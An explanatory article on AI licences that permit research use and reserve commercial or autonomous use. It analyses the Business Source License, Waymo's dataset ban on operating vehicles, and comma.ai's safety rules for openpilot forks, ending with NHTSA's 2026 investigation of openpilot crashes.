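# AI licences that allow research freely and reserve commercial or autonomous use

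## What a tiered AI licence is

A tiered AI licence lets people use an AI program, a trained model or a dataset freely for some purposes and requires the owner's separate permission for others. The free uses are usually for research, meaning study, teaching, testing and publication. The reserved uses are usually commercial, or involve a machine that acts without a person approving each action. Companies have released driving data, driving software and language models under such licences. Some of these licences add a safety condition, under which permission lasts only while the user keeps a particular control in place. Readers worried about accidents will mainly want to know whether each licence requires the user to produce any evidence of safety before letting the system act on its own.

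The word "licence" can mislead here because a software licence, unlike a driving licence, certifies nothing about the software or the person running it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which argues for writing limits on behaviour into AI licences, includes a footnote explaining that "licence" means a legal contract, not a permit or certificate.

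### The parts of a licence

Copyright gives the author of a work, including code, exclusive rights by default. Without a licence, nobody else may copy, distribute or modify the work, except as legal exceptions and the hosting site's terms allow, according to Choose License's *No License*, a guide for programmers. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that almost 70 per cent had no licence (*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, 2026).

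A licence lifts that default for people who keep to its terms. The owner (the licensor) gives up the right to exclude the user (the licensee), within stated limits. Contractor and colleagues add that licensors can only permit what they have the right to permit. This matters more for AI than for ordinary code, because lawyers doubt whether copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

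In their account, a licence identifies at least the licensor, the licensee, the property and the restrictions. A tiered licence has a few more parts, all of which appear in the Business Source License, a short licence that the database company MariaDB published in 2017 for ordinary software. SPDX's public catalogue of licences reproduces the text as *Business Source License 1.1*.

The Business Source License lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the software, build other works from it, and make "non-production use" of it. Production use is reserved unless the licensor adds a limited allowance. The licence does not define "production", although the word determines which uses are reserved. MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* partly clarifies the term by confirming that use in test and development environments counts as non-production.

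The pass-through term keeps every copy, modified copy and derivative work under the same licence. It binds people who got the software from a third party as well as those who got it from the owner. Without it, a user could get around the limits by giving the software to a friend. Open source programmers invented this device to preserve users' freedoms as code was shared and modified. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge borrowing it from the GNU General Public License to preserve restrictions instead.

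Termination is automatic. Any use in violation ends the user's rights in the current version and in all other versions. The route to separate permission takes one sentence: a user whose use does not comply must buy a commercial licence or stop. (The Business Source License also has an expiry that most AI licences lack. After four years at the latest, each version passes to an open source licence.)

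Termination terms can be much harsher than this. The model licence that Contractor and colleagues drafted would let the licensor disable the software remotely without notice, require the user to destroy all copies and certify having done so, and post a notice of the violation on the licensor's website for a year. Remote disabling is a reasonable remedy for a program that captions photographs, but it could cause an accident if the program is steering a vehicle at the time.

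### Why a tiered licence is not open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the ten criteria that most programmers accept as the meaning of "open source". The sixth criterion in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a licensor to restrict use of a program "in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. Lawyers call such a limit a field of use restriction, as Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) explains. According to the annotation, the rule is meant to prevent "license traps" that keep open source out of commercial use. A licence that is free for research but reserves business use is the kind the rule was written to exclude. A licence that reserves unattended robots also fails, because it too restricts how the program is used.

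The Open Source Initiative has a second, less discussed ground for refusing a licence. It holds that users must be able to satisfy every condition without involving the rights owner, and that a licensor may not impose an extra step such as registration or buying another licence. A requirement to write to the licensor first therefore disqualifies a licence, whatever the letter has to be about.

The argument for the rule is that nobody can know beforehand what a technology will turn out to be good for. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* made this argument when Meta released its language model Llama 2 with limits on some commercial users and a list of banned purposes. It gave the example of the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. Contractor and colleagues argue that developers should be able to limit where a model is used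 precisely because it can end up in a setting far from anything they intended. Both sides are right that uses are hard to predict, but the open source argument is strongest where the surprises are likely to be good and weaker where the developer already knows of a setting in which the model fails.

The Initiative objects to the label "open source", not to Meta's right to set limits, and the label has proved hard to police. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral released its Medium 3.5 model under what Mistral calls a modified MIT licence, which adds an exception based on revenue to the well-known permissive licence. RedMonk considers licences modified in this way to be neither MIT nor open source.

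In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers proposed reserving "Open Weights AI" for models whose weights come under a true open source licence, and using "Weights Available AI" where the licence carries commercial, geographical or use-case restrictions (G7, 2026). According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many people call any downloadable model "open weight", whatever its licence. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the ministers' terms to 40 prominent models that were not fully closed and found half in each group. Not every licence in the restricted half is tiered, since some only forbid certain purposes. Developers who want no such restrictions can choose a permissive licence, such as the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, which was written for models.

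### How licensors sort their users

Some licensors set terms according to who the user is. Meta's licences for its Llama 3 models, for example, exclude people in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises this restriction as unexplained. A term that offers free use only to universities also depends on who the user is.

Other licences set their tiers by purpose. A non-commercial licence freely allows uses not mainly intended for commercial advantage or payment, though the exact wording varies. A use restriction also depends on purpose, but it forbids named purposes to everyone, whether or not they would pay. Responsible AI Licences, a family of templates, rely on such restrictions.

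The Business Source License restricts production use regardless of motive. A company can experiment for profit without paying until its system goes live. A charity that runs a free live service needs a commercial licence from the first day, unless the licensor has made an exception for that use.

Some language model licences impose extra duties above a revenue threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI included one in the licence for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars of monthly revenue had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). For the later Kimi K3, companies that resell the model as a cloud service and take in more than 20 million dollars a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected calls that figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models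 already exceeds it.

Tiers can also depend on supervision, meaning whether a person can intervene before the model's output takes effect. Contractor and colleagues drafted a clause for a program that rates the mood of a text. Because the program handles sarcasm poorly, the clause requires the licensee to add "human intermediaries" when using it on informal speech or unfiltered social media. For a program that recognises objects in images, they suggest that a licensor could restrict use in autonomous agents because the program makes more errors in poor light. However, the clause they drafted for it covers law enforcement, security and surveillance, and does not mention autonomous agents. A supervision test needs careful wording because approving each action is very different from being able, in principle, to press a stop button.

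Some licence conditions depend on the licensee's identity or revenue. Others depend on whether the running system is in production or supervised, or on its purpose, which is partly a matter of someone's intentions. A licensor who relies on revenue alone will therefore treat a machine the same way whether it is in a laboratory or crossing a road.

### Asking, keeping a control, and showing evidence

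The tests determine whose use is reserved, but not what the licensor then demands of that user. People often confuse three different demands.

One way to get permission for a reserved use is to ask the owner first and negotiate terms, which usually include payment. The Business Source License is a pure example because its public terms do not require a buyer of the commercial licence to prove anything about how the software behaves, though an owner might raise safety in the negotiation.

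Another condition is that the user keep or add a safety control, without having to contact anyone. Contractor and colleagues mention an earlier set of proposed "ethical license terms" for robots, which would have required a kill switch. A term like this might satisfy the Open Source Initiative's rule against having to consult the owner, but it would probably still violate another of the ten criteria, the right to modify the program. It is also limited as a safety measure, because a licensee can comply without ever finding out whether the switch works in conditions such as rain.

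The most demanding condition is to show evidence of safety before deployment, in the form of test results, an outside assessment or a regulator's approval. A clause in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which govern a set of medical AI models, comes close. It requires users, "when applicable", to seek authorisation from the relevant health regulator. The duty applies only where authorisation is required, and users must seek it but not necessarily obtain it. The evidence would go to the regulator, not to Google, and Google sets no safety standard of its own in that clause.

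In the object-recognition example, the evidence comes from the licensor, whose own published test record justifies the restriction. The proposal includes no way for a licensee to lift the restriction by presenting better results.

### One robot and four users

The tests can give different results for the same case. Suppose a company publishes a model that steers a small delivery robot along pavements by turning camera images into steering and speed commands. Four parties download it.

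A university lab runs the robot on campus to study how it behaves near pedestrians. A researcher walks behind and approves each manoeuvre on a tablet before the robot makes it. The university as a whole takes in 500 million dollars a year.

A hobbyist sends a home-built robot to the corner shop to fetch the hobbyist's own groceries. Nobody watches it.

An analysis firm with 3 million dollars in revenue owns no robots. It feeds recorded street video to the model, studies the resulting commands, and sells written reports to insurers.

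A fleet operator with $60 million in revenue runs 200 robots for restaurants. The robots drive themselves, and a few control-room staff respond when one gets stuck.

Suppose the company is choosing between five versions of its licence, each with a single test. "Reserved" means the user has left the free tier.

| User | Who they are (companies are reserved) | Purpose (commercial use is reserved) | Production (serving customers or other outsiders is reserved) | Revenue (over $20 million a year is reserved) | Supervision (acting without approval of each action is reserved) |
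|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | Free | Free | Free | Reserved, if the whole university's income counts | Free |
| Hobbyist | Free | Free | Free | Free | Reserved |
| Analysis firm | Reserved | Reserved | Unclear | Free | Free |
| Fleet operator | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |

Only the fleet operator is treated the same way under every licence. A non-commercial licence lets the hobbyist run an unsupervised robot on a public pavement for free, but requires the analysis firm to ask permission even though its use of the model could not physically injure anyone. Under a supervision test, the hobbyist has to ask and the firm does not. The results differ because "commercial" is about money and "autonomous" is about control, so a licence that restricts one does not automatically restrict the other.

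Small changes in the facts move people across some lines but not others. If the hobbyist starts carrying parcels for the neighbours as a favour, that is production use, though still not commercial. If the researcher swaps the tablet for a stop button, the lab crosses the supervision line as worded here, but would not cross a looser one that only required somebody able to intervene. The fleet operator would have been free under the revenue test in its first year, with 2 million dollars of revenue and the same 200 robots.

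The three demands are independent of these distinctions. If the licence requires permission, the fleet operator pays a fee and carries on. If it requires users to keep the robot's emergency stop, the operator and the hobbyist can both comply without telling anyone. Only a demand for evidence would oblige either of them to find out whether the robot stops for a child.

### Why licensors draw tiers

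Revenue is the motive licensors most readily admit. MariaDB says it adopted the Business Source License for MaxScale so that it could have "a sustainable business" while keeping the code public and charging only for production use. Such a company loses little revenue by allowing free research use, since most researchers would never have bought the product, and some of them will improve it. A related motive is to keep rivals from building on the work, which the Open Source Initiative assumes is the reason for Meta's commercial limit.

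Liability gives licensors a reason to reserve the uses most likely to hurt someone. The Business Source License provides the software "as is", and the model licence of Contractor and colleagues makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. Such disclaimers are also standard in permissive licences, so a licensor does not need tiers to get them. But if a company has reserved a use that leads to an accident, it can also point out that it never allowed its model to be used that way. It is unclear how much that would help in court.

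A licence is also a public document, and companies know that people judge their character by it. Contractor and colleagues count this in favour of behavioural terms, which they call a strong signal that the owner takes its ethical responsibilities seriously. They also warn that if nobody enforces the terms, the signal is "ethics washing", an empty show of concern.

The safety motive comes from what developers know about their own systems. A developer may know that a model hasn't been tested against deliberate attack, was trained on data from one region, or fails in the dark, and still want other researchers to have it. Contractor and colleagues discuss the alternatives of withholding the model, releasing only parts of it, or waiting for legislation, which tends to come late. A developer can attach a licence on the day of release without anyone's help.

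## Waymo's ban on using its research data to operate vehicles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has given driving data to researchers since August 2019. The first release of the Waymo Open Dataset held 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Waymo's cars recorded them in four parts of the United States with cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance by laser). Waymo said the clips came with 12 million three-dimensional labels marking vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Such labels are expensive to make, and researchers need them to train a detector, the part of a driving system that finds other road users.

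The *Waymo Dataset License Agreement for Non-Commercial Use* (Waymo, 2025) is free, but it bars licensees from using the data, or any model trained on it, to operate a vehicle.

### What Waymo counts as non-commercial

The licence covers only "Non-commercial Purposes", which Waymo defines as research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experimentation. People at companies qualify too if their work has one of these purposes. For example, Waymo's *FAQ* allows a researcher at a technology company to experiment on internal systems, present the resulting algorithms at a conference and release the training code. A company may also use the data to produce scores for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and repeat those scores in its marketing.

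The definition excludes purposes aimed "primarily" at commercial advantage or payment. Waymo is stricter about litigation, licensing and enforcement, and excludes any purpose directed at them "even in part". A university that analysed the data partly to support a patent suit would lose its permission, however much research it also did.

Waymo's agreement also defines "production system", a term the Business Source License leaves undefined. It means a system whose main purpose is to serve customers or other outsiders, whether or not anyone pays. A free campus shuttle would count, as would a free website that labels street photographs for the public.

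The broadest definition, "Derivative IP", covers any model, software or algorithm developed using the dataset, including a model trained only partly on it. It also covers any invention "conceived or reduced to practice, directly or indirectly" through using the data. Copyright alone would hardly cover such inventions, since an engineer who gets an idea from studying the clips has copied nothing. Waymo uses this definition for attribution and for a promise about lawsuits, but words the vehicle ban more narrowly.

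### The vehicle clause

Section 4 restricts the use of the dataset, of models trained or refined on it, and of the weights of those models "in whole or in part". The licensee must not use them to operate a vehicle or assist in operating one, put them in production systems, or use them for "any other primarily commercial purposes".

The ban on operating vehicles has no exceptions. Waymo's FAQ lists testing a prototype detector on a test track, by an engineer at a driverless-car company, among the forbidden uses. The clause does not distinguish between companies and universities, so a professor who ran a trained detector in the lab's own car on a closed road would break section 4 even if the work were purely for a paper. A hobbyist's "personal experimentation" likewise cannot include operating a vehicle.

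The ban also applies when a human is driving. A system that only warns the driver about pedestrians presumably assists in operating the vehicle, so the clause is quite different from a supervision test. The university lab with the delivery robot would need Waymo's permission if a pavement robot counts as a "vehicle", which Waymo does not define.

Licensees can still train models, score them on recorded clips and run them in simulation. They can probably also share ideas. Section 4 does not mention the bare design of a model or the code that trains it, so a company that reads a paper and trains the same design from scratch on its own footage appears to be outside the vehicle ban. This is not certain, because the attribution sentence Waymo offers for all Derivative IP, including software, includes a notice that Waymo's terms govern recipients' use of the work.

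### From a university's detector to a shuttle

Suppose a university trains a pedestrian detector on the dataset and publishes the weights. A shuttle company then downloads the weights, trains them further on its own footage (fine-tuning), and uses the resulting model in its vehicles.

The university becomes bound by the agreement when a researcher registers and accepts the terms. The researcher must either have authority to accept the terms for the university or have confirmed that someone with that authority has already registered. Training the detector is research, so the basic grant covers it.

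At publication, section 2 treats data and models differently. The university may print small extracts of the data in its paper, but may give copies of the dataset only to people who have registered with Waymo and accepted the terms. It may give the weights to anyone, on four conditions:

- a prominent notice must tell recipients that the model comes under Waymo's agreement and that any further use or modification is subject to the non-commercial limits;
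- the agreement must apply to the whole model;
- every recipient must get a copy of the agreement;
- the model must carry Waymo's attribution.

The university may add its own terms only if they don't conflict with Waymo's. It therefore cannot release the weights under a permissive licence such as MIT.

The shuttle company has never registered with Waymo or agreed to its terms, but section 2 applies the agreement to it as a recipient of the model. Whether such a term binds someone who never agreed to it is a question for the courts, discussed in a later section. If it does bind the company, the ban still applies after the company fine-tunes the model, even on a million images of its own, because section 4 covers weights used "in part" and sets no minimum for Waymo's contribution. The company's use probably stops qualifying for the free tier before any shuttle moves, since it is fine-tuning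 the model to build a commercial service.

Once the shuttle carries passengers, the company breaches both the vehicle and production items, even if the rides are free and an attendant sits at the controls. The second half of section 4 then voids rights in the model "ab initio", as if they had never existed. Recipients lose their permission and must delete the model and any copy of the dataset.

The clause is oddly drafted because it applies when a published model is "used" in breach of the agreement, but does not specify whose use counts. If the clause is read literally, the shuttle company's misconduct could cancel the university's right to have made the detector, along with the rights of every other lab that downloaded it. The university would reply that Waymo can only have meant the party at fault, and section 9 is worded in that narrower way, ending the rights of a licensee who fails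 to comply.

### What Waymo gets in return

Under section 5, each licensee promises not to bring or support any claim against Waymo or its affiliates for infringing the licensee's rights in Derivative IP. The promise takes effect immediately and binds licensees who follow every other term. If a university uses the dataset to develop a way of spotting cyclists at dusk and patents it, the university may not sue Waymo for using the method in its taxis, and may not put its own trained detector in a car.

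A breach gives Waymo an actual licence to the same rights, in addition to the promise not to sue. The two clauses that create this licence differ slightly. Section 4 activates it when a published model is misused, apparently by anyone, while section 5 activates it only if "You" commit the breach. A university whose published model was misused by someone else would therefore rely on section 5.

Waymo also runs annual competitions on the dataset, with separate rules that favour the company further. The 2025 rules require every entrant to grant Waymo a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to the submission, including any supporting code and the technical report (Waymo, 2025). Waymo may sell products that incorporate this material. If the competition rules conflict with the dataset licence, the competition rules prevail. The twelve cash prizes that year totalled $72,000.

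In *Challenges as catalysts*, a study of Waymo's contests from 2020 to 2023, Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske (2024) describe the contests as a cheap way to get skilled work done and draw young researchers towards Google's tools. They compare a prize fund of $15,000 with a base salary of about $136,000 for one Waymo software engineer. The comparison makes the contests look a little cheaper than they are, since most entries will never be useful to Waymo and the dataset cost a great deal to build, as Hind et al. acknowledge.

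### Safety or competition

Waymo's only requirement for a company that wants to use the data commercially is that it ask first, by writing to an email address given in section 8. The agreement lists no test, crash record, outside assessment or regulator's approval that would qualify a model to operate vehicles, and the word "safety" does not appear in it. The public terms treat an operator with a government permit and years of clean driving the same as a beginner, and Waymo could choose to grant the beginner a licence.

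Waymo may still have had accidents in mind. The ban covers vehicles that earn no money, which a limit on commercial use would not need to do. There are also good reasons to keep a student's detector, trained on clips from a few American cities, out of traffic. Waymo describes the dataset as only a fraction of the data it uses to train its own driving system. It also says that nobody should use the dataset to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle. This isn't much of a safety warning, because the reason given in the FAQ is that the clips mix human and automated driving without labels, so nobody can tell from them how well the automated system drove.

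The competitive reading fits more of the text than the safety reading does. Waymo opens Section 4 by explaining that the restrictions are meant to ensure that people use the dataset only for non-commercial purposes. The phrase "any other primarily commercial purposes" treats vehicles and production systems as commercial uses too. The item on production systems covers web servers, which pose no physical danger. In Waymo's example of the engineer at the test track, the company uses the model as a "placeholder" until it has collected enough data of its own. This would save a rival money, and a licensor concerned about safety would want a prototype tested on a closed track.

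Competition can also explain why the ban covers vehicles operated without payment. A rival could describe almost any prototype as research. With a ban that covers all vehicles, Waymo doesn't have to argue over whether a particular test car is "primarily" commercial.

Statements from the launch are consistent with this but don't settle it. Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, explained the release by saying that the field lacked suitable datasets and that Waymo wanted others "thinking about our problems", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Releases a Self-Driving Open Data Set For Free Use*. Waymo's announcement gave no safety reason for the limits. IBTimes' *Google Waymo launches self-driving 'Open Data Set' to further research* assumed they were meant to stop competitors such as Uber from benefiting. Whatever the motive, the ban will keep some untested models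 and any well-tested ones off the road.

### The 2019 terms and the Waymax simulator

The first version of the licence, dated August 2019, had the same title, according to the dataset's Waymo listing. Inverse's *Waymo's Huge Self-Driving Car Dataset Could Help Researchers Toward Level 5* reported at the launch that the licence would forbid a carmaker to use the data in commercial vehicles, so some limit on vehicle use has existed since the dataset's release. A commenter on Slashdot complained that the original terms did not allow researchers to redistribute trained models, which would stop others from checking published results. If the commenter read the terms correctly, Waymo has since relaxed them, but a single anonymous comment is weak evidence.

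In 2023 Waymo also released research software called Waymax, a traffic simulator that represents cars and pedestrians as simple boxes. Waymo built it to draw on more than 570 hours of recorded driving from the motion part of the dataset (Waymo, 2023). The simulator has its own licence, the Waymax License Agreement for Non-Commercial Use, and Waymo tells users in the *Waymax* setup instructions to apply for access to the dataset as well. Anyone who follows those instructions is bound by both sets of terms. A driving program trained in Waymax on those recordings would be a model trained on the dataset, so the vehicle ban would still apply to it outside the simulator.

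### Whether published models carry the notice

Some publishers are careful to include the notice. pci-lab's *WorldFlow3D*, a model that generates three-dimensional street scenes, carries the notice and attribution and links to the agreement. Its code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but pci-lab warns that this gives no rights to the weights. *Ours_Waymo_ArmGS*, a set of models that render street scenes from new viewpoints, includes an archived copy of the agreement and repeats the ban on vehicle operation. A companion release, *Ours_Waymo_ADGS*, has a shorter notice and refers users to the full terms.

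Only the ArmGS notice mentions vehicles. Waymo requires publishers to point to the "non-commercial restrictions", and a hobbyist who reads no further could reasonably conclude that the licence allows using the data to operate a home-built car.

Other publishers leave the limit out. mca183's *Open-Rig3R* model card lists an MIT licence for a model trained on a small part of the dataset. It mentions that Waymo's data has separate terms, but not that those terms govern the model. Two datasets on Hugging Face whose names suggest Waymo data also omit the limit. UVA Computer Vision Lab's *waymo_preprocessed* is labelled Apache 2.0 and oceanfish's *waymo_train* is labelled MIT, and their descriptions contain nothing except the label. An article on All Things Open, a site about open source, described the whole dataset as Apache 2.0. By contrast, mickeykang's *Ev-Waymo* shares a sample of the dataset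 and clearly states that Waymo's licence governs it.

These few examples cannot show how common the omission is. MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf benchmark, avoids the problem by making users accept a Waymo agreement before they download either the data or a trained detector, according to its *3-D Object Detection using PointPainting*. Waymo's licence does not require that step for models, but the step means that people who get the detector from MLCommons have agreed to terms, which the shuttle company never did.

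## openpilot's research label and its safety rules for modified versions

comma.ai, a small company in San Diego, publishes driving software called openpilot with a notice that it is for research only, but also sells the device that runs it in people's cars. Depending on the car, openpilot either steers and controls the speed or only steers, while the driver watches the road. Unlike Waymo's licence, which forbids using its research data in vehicles, openpilot's copyright licence reserves no uses. comma.ai instead attaches its safety conditions to the openpilot name, which it owns, and to its servers.

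### The comma one and NHTSA's order

George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the first iPhone, founded comma.ai in 2015. Its first planned product was the comma one, a $999 box that would fit where the rear-view mirror goes and improve the driver-assistance features built into certain Hondas and Acuras.

Regulators objected twice before the device went on sale. California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent Hotz a cease-and-desist letter in January 2016, according to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). Hotz replied that the state's requirements did not apply, because a driver had to monitor the comma one constantly. (Government permits for automated vehicles, which a later section covers, often depend on the same distinction.)

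The second objection came on 27 October, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent comma.ai a special order with 15 questions. The company had to answer under oath by 10 November and could be fined up to $21,000 a day if it failed to respond. NHTSA asked how owners would install the device, what its limits were, how it might malfunction and what comma.ai had done to make sure it was safe. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) calls most of the questions "fairly pedestrian". The last few were more awkward for comma.ai because they concerned the mirror, which a federal standard requires.

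The fines were for not answering, but NHTSA also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective. Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016) quotes NHTSA urging comma.ai to hold the product back "unless and until you can ensure it is safe". Hotz had argued that the comma one left the driver fully responsible. In the letter, as quoted by The Robot Report, NHTSA called this "insufficient" because some drivers were very likely to use the product beyond its intended purpose.

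NHTSA was therefore asking for evidence of safety before deployment, the most demanding of the three kinds of condition described earlier. The next day, Hotz announced on Twitter that he was cancelling the comma one, complaining that the agency had opened with threats.

On 30 November comma.ai published openpilot's code, along with plans for a device that hobbyists could build. Korosec (2016) wrote in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that the release was meant to get round the regulators and to improve the software quickly. Hotz also wanted the data. He told Korosec that if 100 people built the device, comma.ai would have the second-biggest network of such cars, after Tesla's. He compared the plan to Google giving away Android to keep people on its network.

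### A research notice beside an MIT licence

openpilot's README, the introductory page that accompanies the code, has a short section on licensing. Apilot, a modified version of openpilot made for Korean drivers, reprints it. The section contains a statement that openpilot comes under the MIT licence (with other licences for some parts), a paragraph making users cover comma.ai's losses and legal costs if their use leads to a claim, and a notice in capitals. The notice describes openpilot as "ALPHA QUALITY SOFTWARE FOR RESEARCH PURPOSES ONLY" and adds "THIS IS NOT A PRODUCT".

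The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software for any purpose, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It has no terms about research or road use. A garage could charge customers to install openpilot, and a rival could sell a device running its own version, without breaching the licence, though vehicle law might still stop them.

comma.ai could argue that the notice narrows the licence, since the two appear together and the notice contains the word "only". This is a weak argument. If research were a condition of use, every owner who drove to work with openpilot would be in breach, and comma.ai would be selling them the equipment to do it. The same README lists what a person needs "to use openpilot in a car". The notice also leaves "research" undefined, whereas Waymo spends a paragraph on its definition of non-commercial purposes. It is more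 natural to read the notice as a warning about quality, like the disclaimer of warranty that follows it.

comma.ai's marketing is hard to square with either half of the notice. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999, the same as the cancelled comma one. The company advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have", a phrase that NHTSA quoted when it opened an investigation in September 2026, as Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported. The investigation covers openpilot itself as well as the devices, so the label has not kept the software out of the regulator's reach.

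### What modified versions must keep

Programmers call a modified version of a published program a fork. comma.ai makes forks easy to install. During setup, the device accepts the web address of any version of the software, official or not.

comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* describes two properties that it designed openpilot to have. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change course too quickly for the driver to react. comma.ai takes the steering limit from international standards: at the strongest steering openpilot may apply, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. One metre is roughly the gap between a car and the edge of its lane on an American motorway, so a driver has a little under a second to respond before the car leaves the lane. That limit would do little for somebody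 looking at a phone, which is why openpilot also has a camera that watches the driver and sounds an alert when the driver is distracted or asleep.

openpilot's safety rules forbid forks, or modified versions, from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks that stop excessive steering, braking and acceleration. A fork that changes any of the dedicated safety code loses the right to use the openpilot trademark, even if the change is an improvement. Such a fork must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its changes, and pass them all. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans its makers and users from the company's servers.

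The consequences depend on what the fork's makers have changed:

| Change made in the fork | MIT licence | openpilot name | comma.ai's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving model; safety code and driver monitoring untouched | Permitted | Rules for forks do not remove it | Open |
| Safety code changed; all tests kept and passed | Permitted | Lost | Open |
| Safety code changed; tests removed or failed | Permitted | Lost | Makers and users banned |
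| Driver monitoring weakened; safety code untouched | Permitted | Not mentioned | Makers and users banned |

The second column is the same throughout because comma.ai gave up control over modifications when it chose the MIT licence. It cannot withdraw permission from somebody who weakens driver monitoring. A licence that ends when the user removes a safety control, discussed in a later section, would let it do so. The MIT licence does not cover trademarks or server access, so comma.ai can still use these to enforce its safety rules. This approach also keeps openpilot within the accepted meaning of open source, which allows an author to require that modified versions carry a different name. comma.ai can change the rules at any time without changing the licence.

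The testing rule comes closer to requiring evidence than anything in Waymo's agreement, but the rules do not require a fork's makers to send comma.ai their results or have anyone else check them. comma.ai says it also tests its own releases on real hardware and in vehicles, but the rules require only the safety tests for forks. Those tests cover the limits on what the software may command the car to do, so passing them is no evidence that the fork drives well.

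Anyone may replace the driving model, the neural network that interprets the road and plans the car's path, without losing server access or running a test. In a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai defends this freedom by arguing that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". The company reasons that in a system that a driver supervises, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver should be able to rely on the car not to jerk the wheel or resist the brake pedal, but should never rely on it to take an action. Developers can therefore experiment with models, tuning and sensors as long as they leave the safety code and the driver monitoring alone.

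This is a sensible way to make a large program manageable, because a small piece of code can enforce the limits whatever the rest of the program does. But it depends on an attentive driver. If the car ahead has stopped, the driver is asleep and the software does nothing, the car will crash. The safety code only keeps the software from doing too much, so driver monitoring is the only protection left in this case.

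comma.ai has not always derived its standard for monitoring from its own evidence, either. In the same post, which dates from an earlier generation of its hardware, it said it would accept forks that used either a camera or a check for hands on the wheel, as long as Tesla considered one of them enough.

### How makers of forks have responded

The makers of sunnypilot, another fork, have adopted the rules. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* states that all its official versions follow comma.ai's safety policy, that pressing the brake must always end the software's control of speed, and that releasing the brake must not restore it. Anyone who builds a non-compliant fork faces a ban from both projects' channels. The effect resembles that of Waymo's pass-through term, except that sunnypilot's makers were free to refuse the rules.

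The makers of Apilot, an openpilot fork, tell users that comma.ai has put it on a list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and "various convenience options". They warn that comma.ai will ban a device that runs Apilot and uploads data, and that users are responsible for any ban or accident. They advise anyone with doubts to install the official version or a fork that comma.ai recommends. Despite these clear warnings, the software remained available.

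comma.ai has also used lawyers, if an undated forum post is accurate. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, a developer with the username roxasthenobody98 describes receiving a cease-and-desist letter over a fork for Ford vehicles. This is one party's account, and the only text of the letter is the one the developer pasted into the post.

In that text, comma.ai's lawyers describe the developer's methods as unsafe and cite the company's terms of service, under which people should use openpilot only when they can do so safely. comma.ai "recommends and requests" that the developer stop using openpilot in an unsafe way and stop promoting the practice, but "demands" that the developer stop using its names. The company could insist on its trademarks, but the MIT licence had already given the developer permission to change the code. The lawyers also say that comma.ai will pursue every available remedy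 if anyone is harmed.

The developer reported removing the names from the project and considered the matter closed. Several people on the forum agreed, and one argued that a company unhappy with forks should change its licence. Another sympathised more with comma.ai, pointing out that the developer had switched off safety checks and so could not claim to be doing everything possible for safety. The developer replied that the checks would follow once the system worked. If the developer's account is right, the trademark demand got comma.ai's name removed from the fork but did not change how the fork behaved on the road.

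### Users, crashes and the 2026 investigation

comma.ai claims more than 30,000 cars on the road and more than 400 million miles driven, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade article on the company. Its count has since reached about 415 million. The total is not a measure of miles under openpilot's control. When the count stood at a little over 100 million, comma.ai said that the system had been engaged for 56 per cent of them.

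On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations. It listed five crashes. Two killed a total of three people, and four injured 11 others. Lambert quotes NHTSA's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", meaning stopped or slow cars directly ahead. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in more than one of the crashes, but this does not show that openpilot caused them.

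The public details of three crashes suggest how hard it will be to assign responsibility:

- In September 2025 a Honda Accord in Missouri hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 miles an hour, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court papers, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep.
- In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.
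- In July 2026 a Toyota Corolla in Utah hit a stopped car at about 56 miles an hour.

The Toyota in Louisiana was running a fork called FrogPilot, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). NHTSA says that modified versions may have been involved in some of the crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones. A fork can follow all of comma.ai's rules and still fail to detect a stopped police car, because the rules don't cover the driving model, so the crashes don't show that anyone broke them. Infobae reports that comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can also affect the official software's cruise control.

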